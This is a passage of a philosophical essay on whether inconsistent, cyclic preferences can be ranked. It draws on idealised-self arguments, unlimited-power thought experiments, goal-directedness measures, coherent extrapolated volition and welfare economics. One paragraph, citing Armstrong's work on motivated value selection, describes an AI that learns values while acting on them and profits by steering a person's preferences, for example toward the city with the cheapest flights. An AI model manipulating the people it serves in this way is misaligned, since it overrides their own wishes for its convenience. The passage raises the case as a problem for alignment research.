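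Carlsmith also asks what an ant or a rock would value if it had full information. We could build a galaxy-sized mind from either, but nobody would think that its opinions revealed what the ant or the rock really valued. An owner deciding whether to have his sick dog put down has no reason to consult an all-knowing being that used to be the dog. Carlsmith calls this a hazy worry, not a precise objection. A natural reply is that people, unlike dogs, wonder what they would want if they understood more, and care about the answer. But this reply already relies on the person's own attitudes.

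A deeper problem is that full information does not resolve conflicts among a person's desires. Carlsmith traces the idea of basing value on desire partly to David Hume, who thought that we can learn from facts how to get what we want, but not what to want for its own sake. If Hume was right, even knowing all the facts would not settle what to want for its own sake. Galaxy Joe would still have to choose between competing wants, and between his wants and his wishes about what to want.

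We could add instructions for making these choices, but each instruction needs a justification. Many philosophers recommend adjusting our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. To do this, they have to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Scientists can favour simple theories because the truth is often simple, but this gives us no reason to favour simple values if there is no independent truth about values. It is equally hard to explain why the ideal self should decide in a calm mood and not a passionate one, or what a bias is when there is nothing for it to distort. Some writers imagine many copies of a person debating and voting on what she values, but somebody would have to choose the voting rules.

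Perhaps the person herself should choose how to reflect. If Francene trusts her calm judgements more than her excited ones, we could use the calm ones for that reason. Part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition works this way, since it appeals to what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were. This option suits the idea that a person's values should be her own, but she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about where to go on holiday. We can't resolve that by asking her to use the best method, any more than a group that disagrees about voting rules can settle the matter by voting under the best rule. Her decision might even depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast.

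This option also gives Harriet's wishes about her desires authority over the desires themselves. Most of us side with her wish to be rid of her cruelty, but the wish and the cruel desires are both hers, and we need a reason to give the wish priority. The option also implies that she can't be wrong about the procedure. Yet someone might favour a way of reflecting, learn that it would make her give up something she loves, and reasonably decide that the way of reflecting is flawed. Other people might choose procedures that fix their present beliefs for ever, including the false ones, and we want to object that they would not choose these procedures if they knew better.

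That objection appeals to the person's idealised attitudes, which is circular unless we have already chosen an idealisation. We might try to avoid the circularity by choosing a procedure that Francene would approve of after going through it, but this test is much too easy to pass. If a procedure left her devoted to Los Angeles above everything else, she would judge it by her new values and approve of it. A procedure that left her devoted to New York would pass in the same way, and so would brainwashing that left her devoted to paperclips, provided that it lasted. The test rules out procedures that people end up regretting, but passing it does not show that the result has anything to do with what Francene cared about at the start.

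A mixture of actual and idealised attitudes does no better, because Carlsmith can't find a good place to stop. We could say that his values are whatever ten copies of him would settle on after a thousand years, if another ten copies approved of every step after a thousand years of their own. He asks why we shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another round of checking, and compares this to a game of naming the largest number. Each procedure might contain a mistake that a longer one would remove, and there is no independent truth to show when the checking has gone far enough.

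### If the ideal selves agree

These problems would matter less if different procedures gave the same result. Perhaps anyone who really understood her options would reach the same values, whichever books she read first and however her copies voted. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but offers no evidence for it, and the evidence about real people is not encouraging. Even short arguments about gambles moved students in opposite directions, depending on whether they read Savage's or Allais's.

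Partial agreement among a person's possible ideal selves is more likely and still useful. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Vagueness need not be a disaster either, since there are bald people even though nobody can say exactly how much hair a person has to lose to be bald. Carlsmith might also do well to defer to any of his plausible ideal selves over his present one, even if those ideal selves would disagree.

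A reader of Carlsmith's argument warned that only people who do not yet know what they value have nothing to lose by following some procedure of reflection. For them, if the procedures agree, they will learn their values, and if the procedures disagree, every outcome is equally good. But someone with firm convictions could give up something worth fighting for and get the fairly arbitrary result of a procedure she poorly understands. Carlsmith agreed that it is plausible for people who are more confident in their values to be more cautious about idealisation, and thought that caution might be reasonable for everyone.

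Even complete agreement would not oblige a person to obey. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self. The friend would have to decide how to respond to the fact that he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions, just as he would with any other fact about himself. Carlsmith ends up closer to existentialism than to the view he started with. He still holds that people can be wrong about how to get what they want, and he thinks they can choose how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. But he thinks that when people settle what they ultimately value, they are creating something.

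He admits he has not worked out how such choices can avoid being arbitrary. He expects them to differ from picking one of two identical tins off a shelf, because the person choosing is not indifferent. Another reader asked why the choices need to avoid being arbitrary, since we all start from instincts and desires we never chose.

Carlsmith still uses an imagined adviser, a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and watch how his actions affect other people. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is and can't redesign its own mind, and he trusts it more for that reason. When he imagines letting it copy itself, build a civilisation and expand its mind, he is happy to defer at first. As the ghosts become harder to understand, he feels less and less that there is a fact about whether they have gone wrong. Francene could consult a ghost like the first one about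 her holiday. It could remind her how hot Los Angeles was and how little she enjoyed the crowds in New York. If it still couldn't rank the three cities, she would gain nothing by replacing it with a mind the size of a galaxy, unless she had reason to think that the larger mind's ranking was hers.

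## Imagining an agent with unlimited power

Idealisation makes a person better informed or gives her longer to think. We could instead leave Francene's mind as it is and give her unlimited power. Her actions might then show which city she prefers. Or we could leave her powers as they are and look for the goal she pursues much better than a random agent would. In a third thought experiment, we give the unlimited power to a machine that has to serve her and ask what the machine should do.

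### Removing every obstacle

If Hugo never visits New York, he may still want to go but be unable to afford the flight. If he is rich, has plenty of free time and doesn't mind flying, he probably doesn't want to go very much. Failing to do something shows that a person doesn't want it only if she was able to do it. Unlimited power would make her able to do everything, which suggests an argument:

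1. Someone who can bring something about at no cost, knows that she can, and doesn't do it does not want it.
2. An all-powerful person can bring about anything at no cost, and knows that she can.
3. So an all-powerful person doesn't want anything that she leaves undone.

To learn what Francene wants now, we would imagine giving her this power and see what she did with it.

The argument fits the most popular philosophical theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), this theory holds that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Janet, for example, craves a mango but has none at home and isn't willing to go shopping. If she were all-powerful, she could get a mango without shopping, and she would soon be eating one.

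Francene's case is harder, because we want to know how she ranks three things she already likes. Suppose she can move between the cities instantly and for free. She starts in Los Angeles, prefers San Francisco and goes there, then prefers New York and goes there, then prefers Los Angeles. She will keep circling until something interrupts her. No trader takes her money, but free travel doesn't change her preferences, so she still has no favourite. She could use her power to change her preferences so that New York came first, but she could just as easily put Los Angeles first, and her present preferences give her no basis for choosing between these changes.

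She might also avoid choosing. An all-powerful person could be in three cities on the same afternoon, or move the best parts of each to one place. Joe, who was torn between cake and fruit, could make the cake as healthy as the fruit. This would confirm that he cares about both pleasure and health, but not show how much of one he would give up for the other. People reveal such a preference only when they can't have everything, which happens less often as they gain power.

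Unlimited power doesn't remove errors either. Clara would still take the cake whenever she saw it. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and gets so nervous that she serves that way. With unlimited power, she might bring about whatever she most feared as soon as she thought of it. An all-powerful person's actions mix wants with errors just as ours do, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to her too.

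The first premise also fails for things that a person wants to happen without her help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who wants a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. If she forces the committee to do so, she doesn't get what she wanted. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) describes a man whose best friend has a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he badly wants his friend to be right. With unlimited power, he could turn the substance into water. But he wants his friend to have found the truth without his help, so he would probably leave the planet alone even though he cares whether the theory is true.

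### Wanting without being able to act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures with no power at all. The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings, rooted to the ground, who take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but they are not even disposed to try to act. One of them might hope for sunshine all morning and feel disappointed when it rains. If such creatures are possible, wanting something can't be the same as being disposed to bring it about. Strawson thought that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure when something seems to be the case and displeasure when it doesn't.

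Defenders of the action-based theory could reply that the Weather Watchers would act if they could. We say something similar about a paralysed person, who still has dispositions to act and is frustrated partly because of them. But Milligan argues that not everything someone would do under different conditions is something she is disposed to do now. Otherwise he would already have a disposition to create universes, since he would create them if he became a deity devoted to doing so. Strawson's rule is that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning something into an agent. Without this rule, a heap of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, because it would do so if someone arranged it into a suitable person.

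Milligan adds that the conditions can't include a change in the person's beliefs about what is desirable or about which actions would work. Gandhi might have killed people if he had come to believe it was desirable, but it would be absurd to say he had a disposition to murder.

Giving Francene unlimited power breaks Milligan's rule, because she would have to believe that she could move between cities just by wishing. What she would do with that power isn't something she is disposed to do now. It could still be evidence of what she wants, but only if gaining the power didn't change her wants. Someone who no longer has to worry about money, danger or what other people can do to her may well start to want different things.

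The problem is clearer with a Weather Watcher. To give it power over the weather, we would have to decide how its feelings control the clouds. Most of us would make its hope for sunshine produce sunshine. If we did the opposite, it would get rain whenever it hoped for sunshine, much like contrary Clara at lunch. We prefer the first arrangement because we already think the creature wants sunshine, so the weather it then produces can't be our reason for thinking so.

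Some philosophers would deny that the Weather Watchers want anything. Pineda-Oliva, in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, argues that a desire is a disposition to bring about what one desires. On this view, a Weather Watcher's attitude to the sunshine might be only a wish. It could still have preferences, because wishes can be comparative too. A football supporter watching a match on television prefers one result to the other, although she knows she can't affect it. If Weather Watchers can make similar comparisons, they have preferences that their behaviour would never reveal.

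### Looking for the goal a person pursues best

In a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one contributor proposed a way to assign a utility function to any intelligent agent. It doesn't require the agent to maximise anything perfectly. We take a possible utility function, measure how well the agent does by it, and work out how many random agents would do worse. We repeat this for other utility functions and assign the agent the one by which it outperforms the most random agents. If I(A, U) is how well an agent A does by the utility function U, and R is a random agent, we choose the U that maximises

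Pr[I(A, U) > I(R, U)].

A perfect maximiser scores highest on the scale for its utility function, but an agent can make many mistakes and still do far better than chance. The contributor's example was a chess program that sometimes searches ten moves ahead and sometimes saves time with a simple rule, such as giving check when it can. Many of its moves are poor, but it still clearly aims to win. The contributor thought the same about people. Someone who makes intransitive choices is not choosing the best way to achieve what she ultimately values, but her values may still be transitive.

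This would rule out contrary Clara by assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want. That is usually a sensible normative assumption, but it could misjudge someone who struggles with herself. A smoker who tries and fails to quit every week still smokes far more than a random agent would. By this measure, she would count as someone who wants to smoke and is unusually good at getting what she wants, and her wish to stop would count as a mistake.

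Armstrong objected that nothing we know about the brain suggests a hidden utility function that people carry out badly. He said his own preferences were often intransitive. He also pointed out that we can fit a utility function to anyone by describing every choice in enough detail. For example, we could say that someone strongly prefers to put her left foot forward when she sees a deodorant advertisement on certain Tuesday mornings. The contributor replied that the proposal concerned utility functions over whole possible universes, not over single choices, and that it might have to give simple functions more weight.

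Armstrong then described people differently: various parts of the mind react to whatever comes up, and a more rational part occasionally steps in to prevent losses from money pumps. What such a person ends up choosing depends on which options she meets first. Armstrong asked whether she has no preferences, and the contributor answered that she has a utility function, as the chess program does. But the program's quick rule and its long search are two ways of pursuing the same goal, and Armstrong's description leaves open whether the parts of a person share a goal.

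### Ties between rankings

We can test the proposal on Francene. If an agent tosses a coin for each pair of cities, all eight possible combinations of choices are equally likely. Suppose a utility function gives New York 3, San Francisco 2 and Los Angeles 1. For each combination, we add up the values of the cities chosen from the three pairs.

| Way of choosing | Cities chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|
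| New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | New York twice, San Francisco once | 8 |
| New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco | New York twice, Los Angeles once | 7 |
| San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles | San Francisco twice, New York once | 7 |
| Francene's cycle | Each city once | 6 |
| The opposite cycle | Each city once | 6 |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | San Francisco twice, Los Angeles once | 5 |
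| Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | Los Angeles twice, New York once | 5 |
| Los Angeles, San Francisco, New York | Los Angeles twice, San Francisco once | 4 |

Hugo ranks New York first and Los Angeles last. By that ranking, his way of choosing does better than the other seven. It would not beat all seven under any utility function that orders the cities differently, so the proposal yields his ranking.

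Francene beats only three of the eight, as she would under any utility function that gives the cities three different values. Someone who follows a ranking gets her first city twice, her second once and her third never, so her total exceeds Francene's by the value of her first city minus the value of her third. If this difference is positive for one ranking, it is negative for the reverse ranking, so three of the six rankings always do better than Francene and three always do worse. All six orders of the cities therefore tie, and each does better than any utility function that gives two cities the same value.

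The result is more informative if we add a toothache to the options, which makes six pairs and 64 ways to choose. Francene always picks a city over the toothache. She does better than 59 of the 64 by a utility function that puts the toothache far below all three cities, and no function that puts it anywhere but last can match this. The six orders of the cities still tie, so the measure detects her clear preference for any city over a toothache, but no favourite city.

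Another participant objected that there are many ways to infer a utility function from an agent, and that we could identify the right one only by using human values. The contributor asked whether anyone could sensibly interpret a machine that maximises paperclips as wanting something else. Perhaps nobody could, but such a machine is built around a single goal, and the method is difficult to extend to people.

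*PreDCA* describes a later version, by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, that penalises complicated utility functions. The probability that an agent has the utility function U is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U],

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U in bits. A function scores highly if it has a short description and few random policies do as well by it.

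One reader noticed that this might favour an unhelpful function, which gives 1 for acting exactly as this person's brain would and 0 for anything else. Choosing that function would produce another version of faultless Clara. Suppose a person makes 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and a description of her brain takes 600 bits. A random policy would match all her choices with probability 2^(−1000), so the function's score is 2^(−600) / 2^(−1000) = 2^400. A more sensible function might take only 100 bits to describe, but if a random policy does as well on it with probability 2^(−300), its score is only 2^200. The first function's score would keep rising if the person lived longer and made more choices.

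A different definition of goal-directedness avoids this by comparing the length of the goal with the length of the programs that achieve it. Behaviour is strongly directed at a goal only if every program that achieves the goal as well is much longer than the description of the goal and of the beliefs needed to pursue it. Winning at chess takes a few lines to describe, but playing well takes a much longer program. By contrast, a program that acts exactly like a certain brain needs little more than the description of that brain, which the goal already contains.

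Researchers can also ask how strongly a system pursues a goal, without assuming that it has one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure that works for either a single known utility function or a class of them. A measure of degree describes Francene better than a yes-or-no verdict. Her total is 6, the average in the table, so by that ranking she does no better than someone tossing coins, but she is far better than a coin-tosser at avoiding toothaches.

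### A machine told to do what people want

Unlike these measures, the remaining thought experiment requires someone to act on a person's preferences. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders wanted it to help people. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this wouldn't help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

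Most questions are harder. If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, he would need years of education before he could say how to program a superintelligent machine, and small accidents during that education could change his answer. But some of his present wishes already bear on the question. He would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

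Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. This is their coherent extrapolated volition. He distinguished three ways in which such an extrapolation could go wrong:

- Spread: the result is unpredictable. Someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can predict.
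- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other. She wouldn't want a banana if she got one, but would complain if she didn't.
- Distance: the result would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree with it, at medium distance she would need a long education first, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible, as Carlsmith does with galaxy Joe.

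Francene's preferences among the cities are muddled in this sense, because whichever city she is in, she would rather be in another. They may also have a large spread, if the city she would favour after more thought depends on what she happens to think about first.

Yudkowsky did not want the machine to guess in such cases. It should leave people's options open and wait when the future depends on decisions they have yet to make. Muddled wishes should count for less, so that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might not outweigh a strong, clear one held by 10%. The machine should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying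 existing cheesecake. If the results were too chaotic, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely.

For Francene, this would mean keeping all three flights available and booking none. The machine could still protect her from toothaches, because it doesn't need a complete ranking of her preferences to know that she doesn't want a toothache. Unlike the economists who purify preferences, it could also report that it had found no consistent ranking.

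Yudkowsky was less cautious about some conflicts. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Almost everyone would agree with that result, but the machine reaches it by weakening Fred's hatred and not his scruples. Yudkowsky justifies this by saying that Fred himself wants to be rid of the hatred, as Harriet wanted to be rid of her cruelty. Francene may not want to be rid of any of her preferences among cities.

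The result also depends on how the machine extrapolates. Yudkowsky acknowledged that calling a procedure an extrapolation doesn't make it one, since someone could replace Fred with a potted plant and claim to read his volition from the waving leaves. He hoped that a reasonably good first procedure could work out which procedure people would prefer and then replace itself with that one, but accepted that different starting points might lead to different procedures, each of which would select itself as the one people would prefer.

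Two days after finishing the first version, he decided he had been confusing a way of finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He kept coherent extrapolated volition as a starting point for asking what should come next. But he came to think his rules about agreement and influence belonged mainly to the description of a pleasant world, because they could make it too hard to replace a poor first procedure with a better one. He added that he might drop the whole idea the following year. *So You Want to Save the World*, a later survey of problems in AI safety, lists as an open question whether the idea is even coherent, given how confused human values are.

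### Steering a person by what she meets first

A powerful helper might also influence the preferences it is trying to discover. Armstrong imagines someone who doesn't want to live past 100 but who, every year, wants to live one more year. We arrange her diary, and she has to meet one of two philosophers. One will persuade her to follow her long-term preference, the other her short-term ones, and whichever she meets first will convince her for good. Our choice of appointment therefore determines what she will want. We can't avoid this by asking how she would like to settle the conflict, because she has no firm view until she has met one of them.

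Some readers doubted that her preferences conflict. She can consistently want to live at least one more year and want to die by 100, as long as she expects to change her mind later. Others noted that people don't always want another year, and one reader had met healthy, happy 80-year-olds who felt they had lived long enough. These objections are fair, but a different example could make the same point. If Francene would adopt the tastes of the first well-travelled friend she talked to, whoever introduced them would determine her favourite city.

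One reader suggested telling the person that her view depends on which philosopher she meets, and showing her how she would react to meeting them in each order. She might then reach a better-informed judgement. Armstrong doubted that people have settled views at so many levels, and thought that when their values clash they often decide by emotion and social pressure. Another reader proposed improving people's ability to do philosophy and letting them use it to resolve conflicts between their values. Armstrong asked whether there would be a single way to do that. He thought that problems about values, unlike many problems about rationality, don't seem to have correct solutions.

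The helper might even have a reason to steer people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, shows how an agent that acts on its values while still learning them can gain by manipulating what it learns. For example, a machine with the goal of satisfying Francene as cheaply as possible might introduce her to someone who loves whichever city has the cheapest flights. Armstrong designed an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. But an indifferent helper still has to introduce her to someone first, and its lack of a motive doesn't make one order of introductions more faithful to her preferences than another.

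### Asking one short question

Armstrong instead uses only brief hypothetical questions. At any moment, a person is thinking about very few of her preferences. Someone concentrating on how to explain an idea isn't thinking about her taste in music, although she could tell us about it at once if we asked. Armstrong therefore defines a person's preference between two possibilities as the judgement she would make, and how strongly she would make it, if a friend's question, an email or something on television made her compare them.

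The question has to be short and the first such interruption within a limited period, such as a week. These conditions are meant to leave the helper little room to change her. Nobody could ask every question under these conditions, so the machine would have to estimate the answers. The questions can cover new topics, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong calls this the first tentative step towards coherent extrapolated volition, because it asks what a person would think about something new without making her cleverer.

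Since each question comes first in its own imagined week, Francene's answer about New York and San Francisco can't influence her answer about Los Angeles. But if she really has a cycle, the three separate answers will reproduce it. The wording of a question can also still affect her answers, as it did for the students who read about the disease.

Armstrong expected such contradictions. When a reader asked whether the questions would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make something up, he replied that they would do a bit of both. But he didn't expect the answers to be random. If Francene would choose New York over San Francisco however we put the question, but would change her mind about Los Angeles whenever we mentioned the heat, we would know which of her preferences to rely on. The method records in detail what she would say, but someone still has to decide what to do about the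 contradictions.

### Correct answers and whims

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, thinks any such record misses the point, because when we ask about someone's preferences, we want the correct answers, not the ones she would actually give. She can misunderstand a question or make a mistake, and when she notices a mistake, she would rather we didn't treat it as correct by definition. He also thinks the most important questions are too big for anyone to ask or answer, because they compare complete courses of events, and any question in ordinary English leaves almost everything out. In his view, contradictory answers are noise and don't show that a person has no preferences.

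His opponent replied that whims are all we can observe, and doubted that there is only one way to make them coherent. To call some answers noise, we need at least an idea of how to tell noise from signal. The opponent asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that the noise of actual trading obscures. Nesov said that he didn't understand markets well enough to judge the comparison, and he wasn't proposing a way to find the correct answers.

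He is right that a preference can go beyond what a person says about it. If Francene picked Los Angeles because she had confused it with Las Vegas, her answer was a mistake, and she would say so. There could even be facts about her preferences that nobody can discover. The text of a computer program determines whether the program will ever stop, although we may have no way of finding out. But we know what it means for a program to stop, and we have no similar definition of a correct answer about preferences. Some answers can be mistakes even if not every question has a correct answer.

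We can prove that Francene's three preferences alone don't make any tidy form of her cycle uniquely right. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. If we replace New York with San Francisco, San Francisco with Los Angeles, and Los Angeles with New York, we get the same three preferences in a different order. A rule that used only the pattern of these preferences, and didn't favour any city by name, would therefore have to produce a ranking that the replacement left unchanged. But the replacement changes every strict ranking. For example, it turns New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles into San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York.

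Further facts about Francene could favor one ranking over the others. Suppose she strongly prefers New York to San Francisco and San Francisco to Los Angeles, but only slightly prefers Los Angeles to New York, and often hesitates over that choice. Nesov could then plausibly say that the slight preference is noise and that she really ranks New York first. This assumes that she should give up her weakest preference, but many people would accept that assumption, and Francene might too. If all three preferences are equally strong and she keeps each one on reflection, Nesov would have to point to some other fact about her that makes one ranking correct.

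## Preferences that are partial or indeterminate

The sceptic's first premise was that to have preferences over some options is to have an ordering of them. If nothing about Francene makes one ranking of the three cities correct, this premise implies that she has no preferences among them. But some ordinary preferences don't form an ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Someone who dislikes sweet coffee can't taste the difference a single grain makes, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. Transitivity would then require her to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she strongly prefers the first. Her preferences among the cups therefore don't form an ordering, but it would be absurd to say she has none.

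### Hard choices and small improvements

The sceptic could reply that she would rank all the cups if her tongue were more sensitive. Choices between very different things are harder to explain away. The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone choosing between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, when neither seems better. An extra $1,000 would improve the legal career slightly, but it need not make that career better than philosophy. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, sets out the argument that philosophers build on such cases:

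1. She prefers neither career to the other.
2. She prefers the legal career with the extra $1,000 to the same career without it.
3. She does not prefer the legal career with the extra $1,000 to philosophy.
4. If her preferences were transitive and she were indifferent between the two original careers, she would prefer the legal career with the extra $1,000 to philosophy.
5. So if her preferences are transitive, she is not indifferent between the two original careers, and her preferences are incomplete.

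Mira had the same kind of gap in her preferences between her Fabergé egg and her wedding album, since an extra dollar didn't settle the choice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite two recent experimental papers as evidence that real people have such gaps.

Philosophers disagree about what a gap is. Ronald de Sousa, who introduced the argument in 1974, concluded that the options are incomparable. Others think it is vague which option is better. Chang thinks the two careers are on a par, which she takes to be a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. If options are on a par, we can compare them, but a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. Law and philosophy seem comparable, because a bad enough job in philosophy would clearly be worse than a good one in law. Donald Regan denies that a fully rational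 person would accept the first three steps together. He thinks she should say only that she is unsure how the careers compare.

Raleigh objects that the argument also works in reverse. Someone convinced that preferences must be complete can accept the first three steps, infer that the person is indifferent between law and philosophy, and conclude that her preferences are not transitive. The example shows that she can't satisfy both conditions, but not which one she violates. To decide that, we need an independent reason for trusting transitivity more than completeness. Raleigh mentions a study by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that most people would violate transitivity in hard cases.

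This objection doesn't help the sceptic, because whichever condition the person violates, she has no ordering of the three jobs and still prefers a higher salary for the same work. Richard Jeffrey's weaker condition, that her preferences could be extended to a complete ordering, doesn't support the premise either. She meets that condition if she neither prefers one career to the other nor is indifferent between them, but if she is indifferent between philosophy and both versions of the legal career, she fails it, and the sceptic would have to deny that she prefers the extra $1,000.

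A person can therefore have preferences without having an ordering. But Francene's case is harder than a gap in her preferences would be, because any two of her preferences among the cities count against the third. We need a way to decide which preferences to rely on.

### Keeping only the choices that never conflict

Economists have proposed rules for extracting a partial ranking from inconsistent choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use this one:

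X ranks above Y if the person never chooses Y when X is available.

They intend it as a guide to what makes someone better off, and it requires no theory about why she chooses as she does.

Suppose Francene picks New York when she can have New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles, but picks Los Angeles when she can have only New York or Los Angeles. Her choice between those two depends on whether San Francisco is available, so they are unranked relative to each other. She never picks San Francisco when New York is available, so New York ranks above San Francisco. She never picks Los Angeles when San Francisco is available, so San Francisco ranks above Los Angeles. All three cities rank above a toothache.

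The result is not transitive, because New York doesn't rank above Los Angeles, but it isn't a cycle either. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Suppose there were a cycle, and we offered her all the options in it together. She would have to choose one, and the rule could not then rank any of the others above it. But in a cycle, every option has another ranked above it, so there can't be a cycle. The proof requires her choice from the whole set, so if we know only how Francene chooses between pairs of cities, the rule just gives her original cycle.

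The rule can also handle irrelevant influences. Suppose a student would pay $16 for a keyboard after thinking about a low number and $56 after thinking about a high one. The keyboard then ranks above $10 and below $60 for her, but it is unranked against $30. The less the number affects her, the narrower the unranked range, and if it has no effect, her ranking is an ordinary one.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule makes as many comparisons as possible while always counting what a person picks as one of the best options she had. Other options can count as best too. When Francene chooses between only New York and Los Angeles, both count as best, although she always picks Los Angeles from that pair. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with the example of someone who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Her choices alone don't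 determine what is best for her. It could be taking nothing, which she chooses from the full range, or strawberry, which she chooses whenever the decision is manageable.

An economist can set aside clear mistakes, such as Norma's choice of the wrong box of fruit, before applying the rule. Bernheim later called this approach "selective deference to choice" and limited the exceptions to cases where people misunderstand how their options lead to outcomes.

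Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that the rule makes few comparisons, and that observing a new choice can remove a comparison but never add one. If Francene picks San Francisco from all three cities on a rainy afternoon, New York no longer ranks above it. If she also picks Los Angeles on another, none of the cities ranks above any other.

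Rubinstein and Salant would rather start with an assumption about how the person decides. Suppose someone orders dessert from an alphabetical menu of apple pie, brownies and cheesecake. On Mondays, she takes cheesecake if there is any and otherwise apple pie. On Fridays, she takes apple pie if there is any and otherwise cheesecake. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves apple pie and cheesecake unranked. But suppose she reads down the menu and takes the first dessert that is good enough, or the best one if none is, and that her standards vary from day to day. On Mondays, she passes over apple pie to reach the cheesecake, so apple pie must fall short of her standards and she must prefer cheesecake. She takes apple pie on Fridays only because she is less demanding and it comes first. *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (2014) also argues for basing welfare judgements on a model of how people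 choose.

Such a model can even imply the opposite of a comparison on which all the person's answers agree. Suppose someone ranks four cities as Chicago, Boston, Austin, Denver, and on another day as Denver, Boston, Austin, Chicago. She puts Boston above Austin both times. But suppose that whenever she mistakenly swaps two cities, she also reverses the order of any cities between them in her true ranking. Only two true rankings then fit both answers: Chicago, Austin, Boston, Denver; and Denver, Austin, Boston, Chicago. Both put Austin above Boston.

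Few people are likely to make mistakes this way, but the example shows that even unanimous choices can mislead us if the person's errors follow a pattern. Her choices can rule out some models of those errors, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that they can't single out the right one.

### Finding the closest ranking

Another approach is to look for the complete ranking that fits the person's choices best. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, take each possible ranking and count, for every choice, how many of the available options rank above the one she picked. They weight each count by how often the choice occurs, so the total for a ranking P is

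Σ f(A, a) × (the number of options in A that P ranks above a),

where f(A, a) is the share of occasions on which she faces the set A and picks a. The ranking with the lowest total is the closest.

For Francene, suppose that each choice occurs equally often. The table leaves out the weights and shows only the counts.

| Ranking | Choices between pairs only | Also picks New York from all three |
|---|---|---|
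| New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles | 1 | 1 |
| San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York | 1 | 3 |
| Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco | 1 | 2 |
| New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco | 2 | 2 |
| San Francisco, New York, Los Angeles | 2 | 3 |
| Los Angeles, San Francisco, New York | 2 | 4 |

If we know only her choices between pairs, three rankings tie as the closest to those choices, and each disagrees with one of them. These are the same three rankings she could reach by accepting the transitivity rule in the Ohio experiment. If she also picks New York from all three cities, the closest ranking is New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles. That ranking places New York above Los Angeles, a comparison Bernheim and Rangel leave open.

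Apesteguia and Ballester prove that ties almost never occur if the frequencies can take any values, but the frequencies may have nothing to do with what the person wants. Suppose we know only Francene's choices between pairs, and her airline rarely offers New York and San Francisco together. The closest ranking will then be the one that puts San Francisco first and disagrees with her choice between those two cities, so the airline's timetable would have determined her favourite city.

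The two methods can also contradict each other. Suppose that 45% of Francene's choices are New York over San Francisco and 45% are San Francisco over Los Angeles. In another 5% she picks Los Angeles over New York, and in the remaining 5% she picks San Francisco from all three. She never chooses New York when Los Angeles is available, so Los Angeles ranks above New York under Bernheim and Rangel's rule. But the closest ranking is New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles, whose total is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, while every other ranking's total is at least 0.45. The closest ranking puts New York above Los Angeles mainly because of how she compares each of them with San Francisco. That is reasonable if her underlying preferences are transitive, but we don't know that they are.

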